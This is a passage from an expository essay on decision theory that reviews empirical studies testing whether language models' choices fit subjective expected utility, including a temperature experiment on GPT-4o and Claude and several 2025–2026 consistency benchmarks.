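Another objection is that such an agent can trade itself into a loss. If it can't compare a painting with a holiday, it may swap the painting for the holiday, and then swap the holiday for the same painting minus $100. To avoid this, it has to remember what it gave up and refuse anything worse, which is easy enough for a person with two trades to consider but harder for an agent that makes each choice in a separate session with no memory of the others.

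Incomparability also complicates Savage's bonus test. An agent that can't compare the options may not switch when the bonus is added to the one it didn't choose, and so may look as if it has a firm preference. The assessor can tell the difference by adding the bonus to each option in turn over many repetitions. If the agent chooses each option some of the time and the bonus barely changes how often, incomparability is a better explanation than indifference or a firm preference.

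The budget experiments may contain traces of incomparability. In both of Dembo and colleagues' experiments, everyone who violated GARP made at least two purchases that directly contradicted each other. A complete ranking rules out such contradictions even if it contains cycles, so the researchers interpreted them as signs of incomplete preferences. But an ordinary slip can produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the data how many of the contradictions were slips.

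### Caring about the whole gamble

According to Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, Allais meant his gambles as an argument about how a rational person may choose. People often treat them instead as evidence that real people break the rules. If Allais was right, we can't tell whether choosing gambles 1 and 4 is a fault from how many people do it or from the fact that it is called a "violation".

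Savage at first preferred gambles 1 and 4, but after laying the gambles out in a table by ticket number, he decided that his preference for 4 over 3 was an error and reversed it. This is some evidence that the choice can be a mistake by the chooser's own standards. It isn't proof, because other people have looked at the same table and kept their preferences.

The best-developed defense of keeping them is *Risk and Rationality*, a 2013 book by the philosopher Lara Buchak. On her view, utilities measure how much an agent values each consequence and probabilities measure how likely it thinks each one is, but neither determines how the agent should trade off a secure minimum against a small chance of something better. She adds a risk function, r, to represent that tradeoff. The value of a gamble is then the utility of its worst consequence plus each step up in utility multiplied by r(p), where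 p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². Suppose it gives $500,000 a utility of 0.6. Allais's gambles then come out like this:

| Gamble | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain to get 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.11² × 0.6 | 0.0073 |
| 4 | 0.10² × 1 | 0.01 |

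The agent prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, using one set of utilities and the stated probabilities throughout.

Critics object that such an agent violates the sure-thing principle and so has the same trouble sticking to plans as the ambiguity-averse one. Another objection is that caution about single gambles makes little sense for an agent that faces thousands of small independent ones, because it can count on the average. This seems right to me for work like routine claims handling, but the objection is much weaker for a choice someone makes once, such as whether to have a dangerous operation.

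Buchak's formula does not justify the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn if the agent has a single set of probabilities. All four bets have the same two prizes, so the formula always gives a higher value to the bet that is more likely to win, and the usual choices still contradict each other. In the nested tests, her theory can justify only the drop from the one-prior score to the expected utility score. Justifying the drop from the several-priors score to the one-prior score requires defending ambiguity aversion. Nobody defends ignoring better odds when they are known.

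### Redescribing the outcomes

One can also defend Allais's choices without giving up expected utility by arguing that the table describes the outcomes wrongly. Winning nothing with gamble 2 means having turned down a certain fortune, while winning nothing with gamble 4 is just bad luck, so perhaps these are different consequences.

Let $500,000 have a utility of 0.9, and let "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" have a utility of −0.2 instead of 0. The expected utilities are then

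- gamble 1: 0.9
- gamble 2: 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899
- gamble 3: 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099
- gamble 4: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100

The agent should choose 1 and 4, and the contradiction has gone.

But redescribing consequences can remove any contradiction. An assessor could describe every consequence by the menu it came from, such as "$500,000 when the alternative was gamble 2", so that no consequence appears in two problems. Giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent chose and 0 to whatever it turned down would then make any record of choices consistent, including a random one.

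Refusing all redescription is also a mistake, because it can make reasonable choices look inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described someone who politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. If we describe the consequences only as "apple" and "no apple", the choices conflict. But taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several, and good manners explain both choices. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without looking outside them, at what the person is trying to do.

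In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, whether an apple is the last one counts as a difference, but the day of the week on which an agent wins its money does not. Applying the rule requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, which can't be inferred from the agent's choices. So even without an answer key, a consistency test needs someone to decide which outcomes count as the same.

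The decision has to come before the test, and the new description has to apply wherever the difference occurs. This can rule out some popular excuses. Suppose the agent says it dislikes the regret of getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid $500,000 on the same ticket. In Savage's version of the lottery, ticket 1 has that effect in both pairs. If the agent learns which ticket came up, gamble 4 must bear the same penalty as gamble 2, and its expected utility falls to 0.10 − 0.002 = 0.098. That is below the 0.099 for gamble 3, so the contradiction returns. Only a special dislike of having turned down a certainty would remove the contradiction.

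The size of the penalty is worth checking too. If the utility of $500,000 is 0.9, a small penalty is enough. If it is 0.8, the penalty must be more than 1.2, so the agent would have to mind the disappointment more than it minds the difference between $2,500,000 and nothing. I would accept an explanation that needs the small penalty more readily than one that needs the large penalty. An assessor who allows a finer description should report the score under both descriptions, so that readers who disagree about what is rational to care about can use the one they accept.

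### Measuring against a different standard

Someone who accepts one of these defenses may want to measure conformity to a rival theory instead of SEU, which is easier with some of the measures than with others.

| Standard | Choices from budget sets | Softmax sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | With two states and risk aversion, both an exact test and a version of the perturbation index exist | Possible, but hard to fit |
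| Extra weight on the worse uncertain payoff | A budget-share score for each weight | Possible, but hard to fit |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | No practical test without assuming formulas, but the several-priors score is an upper limit | The easiest to substitute |
| Buchak's theory | The one-prior score is an upper limit | Possible, with a risk function to estimate as well |
| Levi's theory | No utility-based score applies | Not possible |

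The softmax rule needs a single value for each option. Maxmin supplies one, but Helzner points out that a minimum over several priors has kinks, which cause problems for his fitting method. Smoothing the kinks adds a second precision parameter that is hard to separate from α. Smooth ambiguity models avoid the kinks by averaging over the possible priors, after a transformation that gives extra weight to the bad cases. Levi's theory gives no single value to an option, so the method cannot be applied to it.

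For choices from menus, the most adaptable measure is the number of choices an assessor must drop to make the rest fit a theory. The assessor needs only a list of which choices the theory permits together, so the measure could even work for Levi's theory if the assessor first fixes the permitted range of probabilities and utilities.

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. An assessor could put its formula into the softmax rule and get a number. For gains with known odds, the later version of the theory weights probabilities in the same general way as Buchak's. But Buchak argues that a rational agent may choose this way, while Kahneman and Tversky claim only that people do. Helzner excludes prospect theory as a replacement for SEU because the number would then measure how well a model of behavior fits rather than how closely an agent meets a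 standard of good choice.

The difference appears when the same amounts are presented as gains or as losses. Suppose an agent receives $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Then suppose it receives $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both problems, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. People tend to take the certain option in the first problem and gamble in the second, as prospect theory predicts. If the assessor counts only final amounts, an agent that reliably follows this pattern scores lower under SEU but scores well for its fit to prospect theory.

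## A worked case: two language models judging insurance claims and urn gambles

Helzner tried his method on two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both date from 2024, so the results don't show how current models choose, but they do show the whole method applied to real choices. He tested whether α falls as a model's sampling temperature rises. In *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, Helzner (2026) says he chose temperature mainly for convenience, since it is easy to vary and should change something if the method can detect anything.

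### The two tasks

In the insurance task, the model plays a claims analyst who must forward one claim to two fraud investigators, ideally a claim that both will agree deserves investigation. In the urn task, it chooses among gambles that pay between $0 and $3. Some of the urns have known contents, and others are moderately or highly ambiguous.

Each task has a pool of 30 items, from which Helzner drew 100 menus of two to four items. Each model saw every menu in three different orders, giving 300 choices per task at each temperature. Each model ran at five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, because 1 is the maximum Anthropic's interface accepts. This produced about 6,000 choices in all, and almost all were readable.

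One menu offered four claims:

- a sports injury with matching medical documents
- water damage with photos that didn't seem to fit the reported burst pipe
- a $60,000 theft from a business, with no forced entry, few keyholders and broken cameras
- hail damage that weather data confirmed

At temperature 0, GPT-4o forwarded the theft claim in all three orders, as we would expect if it was responding to the claims' content and not their position.

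### From text to numbers

Each choice went through three steps:

1. The language model read each claim or gamble separately and wrote a short assessment of it.
2. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, turned each assessment into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Helzner then compressed each list to 32 features.
3. The language model saw the assessments of the items on the menu, without the original descriptions, and replied with the number of its choice.

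The statistical model then estimated beliefs, utilities and α from the features in step 2 and the choices in step 3. The temperature setting applied to both the assessments and the choices.

Helzner set the prior for α separately for each task by checking how often simulated agents picked their best option. The prior's median was about 20 for claims and about 33 for gambles, with 90% of the values for gambles between 10 and 124. The gambles tend to be closer together in expected utility than the claims, so an agent needs a higher α to pick the best one equally often.

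### How alpha changed with temperature

| Model and task | Median α, from lowest to highest temperature | Change in α per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | 74, 55, 56, 39, 36 | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, gambles | 110, 107, 100, 84, 52 | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 0.98 |
| Claude, claims | 71, 53, 73, 71, 55 | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 0.56 |
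| Claude, gambles | 85, 56, 82, 53, 66 | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 0.77 |

The medians in the first row come from *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), a report on a follow-up experiment. To get the change per unit of temperature, Helzner drew a value of α from the posterior at each of the five temperatures, fitted a straight line to the five values, and repeated this thousands of times. Some of his earlier posts give −31 for GPT-4o on claims. That figure was 25% too large because the calculation mixed two conventions for computing variance, and the July 2026 paper corrects it.

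GPT-4o's α fell in both tasks, including under each alternative prior that Helzner tried. The evidence supports an overall decline but not a fall at every step. The probability that α fell at all four steps is only 0.12 for claims and 0.09 for gambles, though both are well above the 1 in 120 chance that five randomly ordered values would fall at every step. For Claude, this probability is below 0.01 in both tasks, about what a random order would give.

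The decline matters mainly when two claims are close in expected utility. If they differ by 0.02, an agent with an α of 74 picks the better one 81% of the time, and an agent with an α of 36 picks it 67% of the time. If they differ by 0.19, both agents pick the better one more than 99% of the time.

The decline in α with temperature is also smaller than random sampling of the final answer alone would produce. Suppose temperature affected only that last step, and GPT-4o's log-odds at temperature 1 were exactly proportional to the differences in expected utility. Then α would be inversely proportional to temperature, and so five times as high at 0.3 as at 1.5. The estimates are only about 1.5 times as high for claims and twice as high for gambles. The prior pulls very high values down, which may explain part of the gap. But some of GPT-4o's inconsistency probably comes from other sources, such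 as the order of the options or which other claims were on the menu.

### Why Claude's result is inconclusive

Claude's interval for claims includes a steeper fall than GPT-4o's, no change, and a substantial rise. To find out what the experiment could have detected, Helzner calculated the smallest decline that would give a 95% posterior probability of a negative slope. The posterior for Claude's slope has a standard deviation of about 22.1. In a normal distribution, 95% of the values lie below zero if the center is 1.645 standard deviations below zero, so the smallest detectable decline is

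1.645 × 22.1 ≈ 36 units of α per unit of temperature.

Two other calculations, with different assumptions about the spread, gave 34.7 and 36.0. Claude's α would have had to fall from about 86 at temperature 0 to about 50 at temperature 1. GPT-4o's decline on the same task was smaller, at 24.6.

Even if the true decline were exactly 36, the experiment would fail to detect it about half the time, because estimates vary around the true value. The decline would have to be about 55 to give an 80% chance of detection. If Claude responded to temperature exactly as GPT-4o did, the experiment would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

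Claude's narrower range of temperatures is part of the reason. If the uncertainty about α at each temperature were the same for both models, Claude's five settings would give an interval for the slope about 40% wider than GPT-4o's settings would. Helzner did not calculate a smallest detectable effect for Claude on gambles, but he treats that result as inconclusive too.

Although only GPT-4o showed a clear decline, the evidence favors a difference between the two models but is far from establishing one. The probability that GPT-4o's slope on claims is steeper than Claude's is 0.82, and it hardly changes if the comparison leaves out GPT-4o's highest temperature. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives about 0.79 for gambles. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* calls the analysis exploratory because the comparison was not planned from the start. Helzner first tested GPT-4o on claims and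 then Claude on gambles, and he added the other two combinations because it was unclear whether the model or the task explained the different results.

### Rationality, stages and ambiguity

The estimates don't show that either model is more rational. At temperature 0, the medians for claims are almost the same, 74 and 71. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because each model wrote its own assessments, so the two sets of features differ. As with Ann and Cara, the choices alone also can't fully separate sensitivity from beliefs.

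The experiment also cannot show whether a high temperature makes GPT-4o's assessments worse, makes its choices more random, or both. The decline appeared in both tasks, which makes a cause specific to insurance less likely, but both tasks used the same three steps.

The follow-up experiment reused GPT-4o's assessments of the claims and changed only the prompt for the choice, adding an instruction to pick the claim with the highest probability-weighted utility, so any change in α had to come from the choice stage. The instruction did not raise α. The median was lower at four of the five temperatures, by 5.3 on average, though the 90% interval runs from 21.2 lower to 8.7 higher. GPT-4o still had to reply with only a number, so it could not write out the calculation. Keeping the assessments fixed and varying only the temperature of the choice would show how much of the decline with temperature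 arises at the choice stage.

The gambles are modeled on Ellsberg's, but the experiment can't show whether either model is ambiguity averse, because the analysis can attribute ambiguity-averse choices to pessimistic beliefs. Helzner also combined all three levels of ambiguity in one estimate. Separate estimates for each level might show where choices become noisier, but they still wouldn't distinguish ambiguity aversion from pessimism.

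### How much of the theory the design tests

The most serious weakness is that the statistical model has far more free belief weights (64 for claims and 96 for gambles) than the 29 differences in expected utility that the choices can reveal, so it can give every item almost any expected utility. An agent that always forwarded the claim with the longest assessment would fit this model well and could get a high α, even if it had no view about what the investigators would think. In this application, α mostly measures how closely the choices follow some stable scoring of the 30 items, which many cruder rules require as well as SEU.

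The urn task could have tested more, because when an urn's contents are known, the assessor can enter the probabilities directly. The utilities of the four payouts then determine the expected utility of every such gamble, so an agent that chose by the length of the assessment would usually fit badly. But Helzner's analysis used the urns' contents only indirectly, through what the language model wrote about them.

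Helzner also worries that an outside embedding model may miss distinctions that matter to Claude. This seems less serious, because the statistical model can give different expected utilities to any two items whose features differ. The embedding still affects which patterns of belief the prior makes more likely. It could also have distorted the comparison between temperatures if assessments generated at higher temperatures had more spread-out features. But the typical gap in expected utility implied by the prior stayed between about 0.18 and 0.20 in all the claims conditions, which is too steady to explain why α fell by half.

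The single pool of items is a bigger limitation. A different set of 30 claims might contain more close calls, and temperature might then have a larger or smaller effect. Collecting more choices about the same claims would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other claims.

### What a stronger repeat would change

A repeat should use several pools of items and current models. With 30 items per pool, it should use at most 14 features for claims and 9 for gambles, because any more would again give the model more free weights than there are differences to estimate. Staying under that limit is necessary but may not be enough. The repeat should also include gambles with stated probabilities, entered directly, and vary the temperature separately for assessments and choices.

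It would also need about five times as many choices, or 1,500 at each temperature and preferably from new menus, for an 80% chance of detecting a decline in Claude as large as GPT-4o's. Testing only temperatures 0 and 1 would cut the error in the slope by about a quarter for the same total number of choices, but it would not show what happens at temperatures in between.

Helzner has announced a larger companion study. *Hierarchical Formulation of Multi-Cell SEU Sensitivity* describes a plan to test six language models under three prompts each and analyze all 18 combinations together. The analysis would estimate how much each model or prompt multiplies α. For example, a model with a coefficient of −0.5 on the logarithm of α would have an α about 39% lower than the reference model's. That design uses one pool of items, but the July 2026 paper describes a version with several pools.

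The plan doesn't include gambles with known probabilities. The report on the first GPT-4o experiment, also called *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, acknowledges that the larger study will therefore still not separate beliefs from utilities. *Hierarchical Prior Predictive Analysis* (May 2026) describes checks on the priors to prepare for fitting the real data. As of early December 2026, Helzner appears not to have published any results from the study.

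## What other consistency tests have found in language models

Helzner's study is unusual because it estimates how closely a language model follows subjective expected utility (SEU). Most researchers have tested something narrower, such as whether a model's purchases fit some utility function, or whether its rankings of outcomes are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). A model can pass several of these tests and still violate SEU, and some failures on them are not violations of SEU.

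### Dividing a budget

In 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make budget decisions about risk, the timing of payments, sharing with another person, and food (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*). Andrews puts its average CCEI above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But the experiment used fairly few budgets, each covering only two goods.

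In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. In the risk task, where the two accounts have different exchange rates, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had perfect scores and the two smaller models had nearly perfect ones. In the sharing task, all four averaged between 0.968 and 0.999. People's averages in similar experiments range from about 0.88 to 0.98 for risk and from 0.86 to 0.97 for sharing.

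A program that ignores the exchange rates and prints "50, 50" in every round gets a perfect CCEI of 1. This is because an agent with logarithmic utility and equal probabilities would also put half its points in each account whatever the rates were. The program even passes the exact test for SEU. An assessor who reports a high CCEI should therefore also report how much the choices changed when the exchange rates did.

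Models do much worse on a harder version. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, built budget-like constraints out of five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 permitted combinations of answers, and Seror compared its consistency with that of random choices from the same lists. Only 7 of 39 models, mostly from 2024, were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. About two would do so by luck, so some of the consistency is real, but most of the models were hard to distinguish from random choosers. The short lists explain part of this, since they may have left out the combination a consistent model would have picked. Five dimensions also leave far more room for contradiction than two.

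Evidence that assigned roles lower consistency is weaker than it looks. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini expert roles and reports an average CCEI of 0.127 for a "biotechnology expert" and 0.298 for an "economist". The first figure is hard to believe because Wen counts only 88 GARP violations in the biotechnology expert's 100 runs. At least 12 runs therefore had no violations and a CCEI of 1, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. At that level, removing the contradictions would require cutting budgets by more than 99%. The GPT baseline's figures also conflict. Three violations in 100 runs imply an average of at least 0.97, but Wen reports 0.873. An agent with no expert role also had 99 violations, so the roles can't be the main cause. The null result from Wang and colleagues is much better evidence.

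### Choosing between lotteries

Budget tests like these ask only whether some utility function fits. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, went further and tested the four axioms that together imply expected utility when the probabilities are known:

- completeness, that the agent can rank any two lotteries
- transitivity, that its rankings don't go in circles
- continuity, that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B
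- independence, that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse their order (Allais's gambles violate this one)

Each model's score was the share of its decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that did not, across model families and sizes.

The results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, suggest why. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure amount. Its fitted utility was close to a straight line, and it used the stated probabilities with little distortion. An agent that calculates each option's expected value and picks the highest satisfies all four axioms. So reasoning may improve compliance mainly by letting the model do this familiar calculation, which is possible only when the problem supplies the numbers.

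The same model behaved differently when it wasn't given the odds. Tak and colleagues offered it a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mix, and it strongly favored the known one. Like a single choice from Ellsberg's urn, this preference alone doesn't contradict SEU. The assessor would also need to swap the winning color and check whether the model still avoided the unknown bet, even when offered a small bonus for taking it.

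They also found that prompts telling Qwen3 to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, however good the odds. Its axiom compliance fell only modestly under such emotional prompts. An agent that always refuses to gamble is very consistent, so consistency scores can stay high even when changing a sentence in the prompt has replaced the agent's attitude to risk.

Buchanan and Foster found near-perfect transitivity in 12 models that were not allowed to reason before choosing, although order and irrelevant options affected their choices. The models also avoided clearly worse portfolios and responded smoothly to small changes in risk and return. All 12 were risk averse, to a degree that varied by developer, whereas Qwen3, which did reason, was almost risk neutral. The models and tasks also differed, with Buchanan and Foster describing each portfolio by its average return and standard deviation.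 But a ban on reasoning could easily produce a gap like this, so a model's attitude to risk may depend on whether it can calculate before choosing.

Song and colleagues' transitivity benchmark adds less to this picture, because a Llama model that always picked the first gamble would have passed it.

### Do larger models have more coherent values?

In an influential 2025 paper, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and argued that coherent values emerge as models grow. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the study covered 500 outcomes and 23 language models, and fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices. In a Thurstonian model, every outcome has an average utility plus some normally distributed noise, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment.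 This is closely related to the softmax rule. The fit improved with model size, and it held up under translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing and labels.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether that function also fits new ones. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A, its preferences are circular.

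Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variations of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, three weaker and three stronger in a single respect. Each outcome and its variations formed a "ladder" of seven steps. Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, which gave a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall from one step to the next. For example, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because it drops from 50% to 48%.

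Across 16 model configurations, the score ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. Six models ran both with and without reasoning. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically clear trend across the seven steps:

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
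| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, with the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 family, but it lowered the share of curves with a clear trend in all six. A flat curve passes the monotonicity test because it never falls. If a model prefers every version of "a disease is cured" to "a bus arrives on time", its win rate is 100% at all seven steps, which doesn't show that the model can order the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best monotonicity score and the fewest clear trends, and Ajayi and colleagues note that its average curves were strikingly flat. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from more lopsided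 comparisons. That wouldn't be a fault in the models, since curing a disease may be worth more than any bus arriving on time, but it makes the score a poor measure of how consistent a model's values are in fine detail.

Random noise can also make a curve fail. With 20 independent trials per step, a model whose true win rates rose evenly from 20% to 80% would pass less than 30% of the time. This is less of a problem here because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and found that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

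The order of the steps comes from outside the models under test, so the method contains a partial answer key. Opus 4.6 proposed the order, people reviewed it, and GPT-5.5, acting as judge, removed the ladders that failed its checks. If a model sincerely ranked two steps the other way, the score would count its consistent choices as errors. To guard against this, Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare the steps of each ladder directly, and the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average.

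That is high, but one disputed step can make all 30 curves for a ladder fail. GPT-5.4 without reasoning agreed 99.0% of the time, which leaves about 42 disagreements in 4,200 comparisons. In the worst case, each disagreement falls on a different ladder and makes all of its curves fail, which would explain failures in 42% of curves. The model failed on 58.7%, so even then about one curve in six contradicted an order that the model had fully accepted. Scoring each model against its own ordering of the steps would remove the need for an answer key.

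GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge as models become more capable. They add that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. A fitted utility function can predict most choices by getting the broad order right, because most pairs of outcomes are far apart. Strict monotonicity depends on neighboring steps, where the options are close in value. Ajayi and colleagues' data fit this explanation. When they used the steps to predict choices held back from the fit, the prediction ranked a random win above a random loss about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the steps.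 So the models have broad preferences that generalize, but these contain many small reversals.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of model size depends on the task. In experiments on several model families, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers in tasks about beliefs, but more human-like answers in tasks about preferences. Human-like preferences include the Allais and Ellsberg patterns, which violate SEU, so a larger model's beliefs could fit SEU better while its choices fit it worse.

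### From rankings to behavior

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a utility function that fits a model's answers also predicts what the model will do. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 0.936 and the best model averaged 0.956, so on this test a small model was nearly as predictable as a large one.

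They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either near the top or near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the versions written for the two outcomes without knowing which was which. The version for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the stakes made no detectable difference.

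The writing had room to improve, since entries written with a direct appeal to try hard in the prompt beat the ordinary versions 76.8% of the time. This effect was clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Consequences also mattered in some cases. When winning would fund something generally regarded as harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of comparisons against one written with no sponsor.

This result does not rule out SEU maximization. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1, and that the preferred outcome is worth 1 more than no funding while the other is worth 0.2 more. Effort then adds 0.1 to expected utility in the first case and 0.02 in the second. An SEU maximizer would write better for the preferred outcome only if the disutility of the effort lay between those two figures. If effort had no disutility, it would do its best both times, though the success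 of the direct appeals makes zero disutility unlikely. If the disutility were above 0.1, it would hold back both times. A model might also doubt that any sponsor exists.

The fitted utilities compare outcomes only with each other. They don't show how much any outcome matters compared with following the instructions, keeping the answer short, or whatever else shapes a model's writing, so a ranking of this kind isn't enough to predict how a model will behave at work.

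Even the ranking of outcomes depends on the setting. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order held up, but rankings within a single subject changed a good deal, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated two lives in one region as equal to one life in another when asked directly, a change of that size would make the ratio either about five to one or less than one to one. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

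In a separate test, the models ranked 15 countries on traits such as being "cooler" or more democratic. For each model, the researchers made 60 comparisons of rankings between pairs of contexts. The rankings differed significantly in 33 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more capable model, and in 15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether a model is inconsistent when its choices change between contexts depends on what it is choosing. A model drafting a Reddit post may be picking what such a post would plausibly argue. The consequences of its choices then differ between contexts, and SEU doesn't require the choices to match. If the model is really deciding which of two aid programs to fund, the format of the accompanying text shouldn't affect the decision. In both cases, utilities measured in one context are weak evidence about utilities in another.

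### Stated probabilities and choices

As a shortcut, an assessor could ask a language model for probabilities, treat them as the model's beliefs, and check whether its choices maximize expected utility given them. This works only if the stated probabilities are the ones that guide the choices.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probabilities include all the information behind its decisions, without needing to know its utilities. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease in one session. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide. For example, a model might give a group of patients a 30% chance of having the disease. If 30% summarizes everything the model has gathered from each description, its decisions within this group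 may vary, but they can't be related to who is actually ill. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears, its choices contain information that the stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the disease that the stated probabilities did not, though often only a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability clearly improved predictions of who was ill in 8 of the 16. It reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

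They also checked whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The pattern held strictly in nine combinations and failed outright in one, Llama on childhood fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker version, in which decisions sometimes stay the same as the probability rises.

These results don't show that the models violate SEU, because their choices might fit a different set of probabilities. Imprecise reporting could also produce the same results, for example if a model rounds 26% and 34% to 30% but diagnoses only the patients at 34%. In either case, an assessor should check a model's stated probabilities before putting them into the SEU formula.

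Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, report a closer match. They offered models a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility given those estimates, but the estimates were too high. The researchers chose contracts that each model had a 50% chance of completing, so an estimate of 80% implied an expected gain of $0.60 from a contract that was worth nothing on average.

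This test of expected utility is much easier to pass than it sounds, because there are only three consequences: winning a dollar, losing a dollar and no change. If a loss has utility 0, a win 1 and no change t, an expected utility maximizer accepts the bet whenever its estimated probability of winning is above t. A model that applies any fixed cutoff therefore passes, since each cutoff corresponds to some value of t. The match is also closer partly because the model gave its estimate and its decision in the same session, where it can make the decision agree with the number it has just written. Yamin and colleagues collected the two separately for this reason.

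Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little as failures accumulated, but it went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose. The cutoff helps to explain why such a small change in estimates affected so many decisions. If a cautious model has a cutoff of 0.75 and lowers most of its estimates from 0.8 to 0.7, it will reject all of those contracts when it would previously have accepted them. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates, kept accepting contracts, and made roughly no profit.

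### The test nobody has run

In August 2026, Andrews could find no study that applied SARSEU or a related test to a language model, and none appears to have been published since. Each study above covers only part of what SEU requires. Ajayi and colleagues tested rankings of outcomes with no uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models behave broadly in line with expected utility but, as Andrews points out, didn't test beliefs and preferences together. Chen, Wang and their colleagues tested for a utility function of any form. Tak and colleagues supplied the probabilities in their tests of the axioms, and Barkan and colleagues took them from the model. None checked whether one set of beliefs and one set of utilities, both inferred from a model's choices, could explain those choices when the odds are unknown. Helzner's estimates come closest, but his statistical model is flexible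 enough to fit many other rules.

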